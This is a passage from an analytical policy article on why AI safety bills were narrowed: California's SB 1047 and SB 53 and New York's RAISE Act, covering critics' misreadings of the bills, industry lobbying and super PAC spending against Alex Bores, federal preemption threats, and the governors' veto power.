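Alongside the concessions, Wiener's August amendments tightened the bill in some ways. According to Calvin, they made the state's rules for auditors binding and introduced fines for auditors who knowingly misled the public. Another amendment narrowed an exception for harm caused with publicly available information. The exception would no longer cover a model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon, because an ordinary person could not have found and understood those papers.

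It is unclear who asked legislators to drop the certificate, since no public request explains the change. By 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz was quoting a duty to "retain a third-party auditor", which fits other signs that the certificate had gone by then. Legislators most likely removed it at the Assembly Judiciary Committee's hearing on 2 July, when, according to LegiScan, the committee passed the bill "as amended" by 9 votes to 1. They therefore dropped the certificate, the rule closest to a licence, weeks before Wiener's best-known concessions.

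### Did the critics misdescribe SB 1047?

In September 2024 Brookings identified four subjects on which opponents had misrepresented the bill: how sure developers had to be that a model was safe, perjury, the shutdown duty, and which kinds of developer it covered. *Lies and deception*, an article that the journalist Garrison Lovely co-wrote, accused Andreessen Horowitz of starting many of the false claims. The firm had already rejected Wiener's description of it as fearmongers, telling him that its concerns came from the bill's plain text.

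The critics were wrong about how much certainty the bill required. Its text at the time required only reasonable assurance, but Andreessen Horowitz had claimed that developers must "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for the listed harms.

In the dispute over perjury, Y Combinator warned in a letter that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". That was false, because a person commits perjury in California only by stating something they know to be untrue, so an executive who honestly misjudged a risk would not have committed a crime. Andreessen Horowitz claimed more mildly that the bill would create criminal liability "in some cases", which was true until August. It argued that executives would have to swear to estimates of risks that nobody could measure, so lawyers would advise them to list every conceivable danger and officials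 would learn very little from the certificates. That is a reasonable prediction about how companies behave.

Andreessen Horowitz also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. It based this on the bill's broad definition of a model derivative, which had no minimum size. But the duties fell on "developers", which the June text defined as those who had trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with a very large amount of computing power, so a start-up that made small changes to someone else's model would have had none of those duties. The firm had a stronger case when it objected that the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Wiener added a minimum two weeks later.

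The shutdown duty is a harder case. In an op-ed, Li claimed that this "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI. Lovely and his co-author called the claim false and noted that Li had not disclosed Andreessen Horowitz's investment in her company. Brookings was more cautious. The June amendments limited the duty to modified or unmodified copies "controlled by a developer", but another clause applied it to "a covered model" without that limit, so a reader could reasonably have thought that the second clause included models already released to the public. Wiener added the limit to that clause in August.

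Lovely and his co-author also criticised the House Democrats for claiming that the bill made companies follow voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The claim was out of date. The spring drafts had required some developers to implement that guidance, but since June the bill had only required them to consider it. According to the article, Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, cited the House Democrats in her statement against the bill, and OpenAI then cited both.

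The other side made mistakes too. Eleveld and Jaisimha wrote that the attorney general could sue only after a model had caused harm, and Brookings wrote that harm had to have occurred or be imminent. Both left out injunctions, which the attorney general could have sought earlier.

Brookings thinks misreadings of the bill helped persuade legislators to replace "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and to remove the perjury provision. If so, opponents won some changes by attacking rules that the bill didn't contain. But Anthropic, which had read the bill closely, also wanted it to drop the perjury provision and use reasonable care as the test after a catastrophe, so legislators had a better-informed reason to make the changes.

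### Lobbying and campaign money

California's lobbying reports don't divide a client's spending among the bills it lobbied on, so we can't tell from them how much opponents spent on SB 1047. Some hiring decisions are public, however. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* reports that OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento in spring 2024, and Lovely and his co-author report that Andreessen Horowitz hired one of Newsom's closest advisers.

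In the first half of 2025, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported only about $200,000 of lobbying in Sacramento on all subjects, according to Tech Oversight's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge*. American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, reported $40,000. These figures leave out the busiest months, when legislators rewrote SB 53. In Washington, lobbyists earned a record of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

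Campaign spending has grown much larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. A super PAC may spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. In April 2026 the group said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed, which tracks political money, credits the network's PACs with $75.1 million. One affiliate, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't confirm the larger figure.

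#### The race against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's most prominent target was Alex Bores, who had introduced the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Its affiliate Think Big, which got almost all of its money from Leading the Future, spent $8.16 million against him, according to federal filings up to 1 December 2026 compiled in Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). That was 43 percent of Think Big's spending on the year's campaigns, and Bores was the only candidate it opposed.

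Leading the Future argued in an early advertisement that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). By then the group, which had opposed the original bill, had accepted the weakened version that Hochul negotiated (Newsday, 2026).

Groups that favour AI regulation, including one that Anthropic had given $20 million, spent $19 million supporting Bores, more than twice what Think Big spent against him. Bores still lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

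It is hard to tell from Bores's loss how much Leading the Future's attack achieved, because forecasters had expected Lasher to win and he also benefited from $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Lasher had supported the RAISE Act in the Assembly, and after winning he promised to pursue the same AI policies as Bores.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". But New York legislators did not become more cautious about AI bills. Four months after the primary, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor proposed a much stricter law.

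Money spent in 2026 can't have caused changes that Hochul demanded in December 2025. The threat of that spending might have contributed, because Leading the Future already existed when California narrowed SB 53 and when Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act. But the threat didn't make Bores and his Senate co-sponsor give in quickly, since they resisted Hochul's first offer.

### Four explanations

#### Argument

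If critics won by persuasion, we would expect legislators to have changed the bill where the objections were strong, and critics to have softened in response. Legislators did respond to several good objections, such as those about shutting down open models and planning tests before training. Anthropic also softened, writing on 21 August 2024 that the amendments had greatly reduced its worries about innovation.

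Most other opponents did not soften their position. On the same day, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter marked "OPPOSE", and the next day the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) urged a veto. OpenAI wanted Congress to handle the whole subject through a federal framework, so no amendment to the state bill could satisfy it. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Despite this opposition, the Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

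Arguments on the merits explain less of what happened in 2025. In July the Assembly's privacy committee gave reasons for adding an audit to SB 53. In September the committee attributed the audit's removal to "opposition concerns" without explaining why those concerns were right (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, and three other trade groups wanted further changes, although the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

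#### A change of mind among safety advocates

Some people who wanted stricter rules also moved towards transparency. In October 2024, a few weeks after the veto of SB 1047, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had supported the bill, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed it, published a joint proposal in *Time*. They wanted companies to disclose new capabilities, the goals they train models to follow and their reasons for thinking the models safe. They also wanted whistleblowers protected.

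If such advocates had caused the change, they should have preferred disclosure before they lost, but Kokotajlo did not. In August 2024 he told CalMatters that SB 1047 was a step in the right direction but not enough, and that OpenAI shouldn't "be trusted to follow their own procedures". His later proposal looks more like a search for common ground after a defeat. It came too late to explain the August amendments or the veto, but it may help explain why a transparency bill found support so soon afterwards. Two of SB 53's three sponsoring groups had also sponsored SB 1047.

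Anthropic's position is harder to classify. Its August 2024 letter called transparency essential but warned that, without stronger incentives such as liability, companies could adopt very weak safety practices and risk only public disapproval. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which creates no new liability, and contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. It may have changed its mind or accepted the part of its own proposal that could pass.

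The RAISE Act's sponsors accepted transparency as a compromise. City & State quotes Bores calling California's law "merely a first step", and within months New York legislators were trying to restore audits.

#### Federal threats

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. A revised version of this moratorium used federal broadband money to pressure states, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The moratorium's supporters failed again later that year, and NOTUS attributes both defeats to bipartisan opposition.

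Fear of preemption does not seem to have weakened the state bills. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, with its ban on risky releases, three weeks after the House voted for the moratorium, while it was still pending. Wiener added transparency rules to SB 53 eight days after the Senate rejected the moratorium. He may have waited for the threat to pass, but he was also acting on the final report that the governor's experts had published in June.

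The Brennan Center (2025) reported that the moratorium's supporters were planning another version, and that threat may have made California's legislators more careful in September. But it can't explain the changes to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed while Joe Biden was still president, before the moratorium was proposed.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding. Hochul had sent the RAISE Act's sponsors her terms two days earlier, but the plan for an order had been public for weeks and could have influenced her. It also strengthened the argument for matching California, although doing so offered little protection from an administration that wanted to override both states' laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Hochul presented the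 RAISE Act as an answer to federal inaction, writing on the day she signed it that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI".

#### The governors' veto power

A governor's influence should be most visible late, after legislators have passed a strict bill by a large majority. New York fits this pattern closely. Both houses passed the ban in June, and it stayed in the bill until Hochul insisted on removing it as a condition of signing. In California, Newsom blocked the ban by vetoing SB 1047. Wiener left the ban out of his next bill, and legislators narrowed that bill further just before sending it to Newsom.

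The critics may still have had influence, because they were lobbying the governors too. Jim Steyer, founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said of Newsom, "He needs money from the tech industry." Transformer suggested that Ron Conway, an investor and longtime ally of the governor, might persuade him that SB 53 was too similar to SB 1047. Conway later gave $500,000 to Think Big, the super PAC that opposed Bores.

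Neither governor simply did what the industry asked, however. Newsom signed SB 53 although it included little of what OpenAI had requested, and Hochul's first draft went further than New York's technology lobby wanted. Newsom had warned publicly against over-regulation in May 2024, so Wiener had a reason to narrow SB 1047 that August even if the critics had not convinced him.

The governors' power best explains the loss of both bans on risky releases. It is a weaker explanation for the loss of the auditor's certificate, because legislators apparently dropped that about two months before SB 1047 reached Newsom.
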